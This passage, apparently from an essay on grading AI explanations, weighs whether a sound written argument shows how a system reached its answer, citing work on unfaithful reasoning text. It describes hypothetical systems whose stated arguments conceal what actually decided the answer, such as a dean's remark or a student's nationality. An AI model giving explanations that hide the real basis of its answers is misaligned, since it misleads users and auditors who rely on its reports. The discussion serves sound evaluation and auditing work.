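On one view, an explanation is worth grading if a reader can use it to check the answer, regardless of how the system reached that answer. Similarly, a mathematician may guess a theorem from a few examples and find the proof months later. Other mathematicians can still accept the proof, although it isn't how the mathematician came to believe the theorem. Arcuschin and colleagues warn against treating reasoning text as a complete account of the process, but accept that it can be useful for assessing outputs.

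This is a good defence of grading explanations that rely on proofs, calculations or clear-cut rules. If every step in the explanation about 2,346 is valid, then 2,346 is divisible by 3, even if System B wrote the explanation. A student can likewise check the cited rules to see whether a regulation supports a decision, provided the explanation hasn't left out an exception.

The defence is weaker when an argument supports an answer without settling it. Suppose a university allows a second resit "in exceptional circumstances", and a student was ill for two weeks. A system could argue that the illness was exceptional, or that it left plenty of time to study, and either argument could earn high marks if written well. If a remark such as "the dean is against this" determines which one the system argues, the student sees a reasonable explanation but doesn't learn what decided the answer. A grader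 can ask for the best argument on the other side, but that won't reveal the remark's influence.

A sound argument is also not enough to predict how the system will handle other questions. System B's explanation would earn full marks on 2,346 but give no warning about 2,356. Nor is a sound argument enough for an auditor who wants to know whether a student's name or nationality affects the answers. The auditor has to change those details and ask again, because a fair system and a biased one would both be likely to write an explanation that never mentions nationality.
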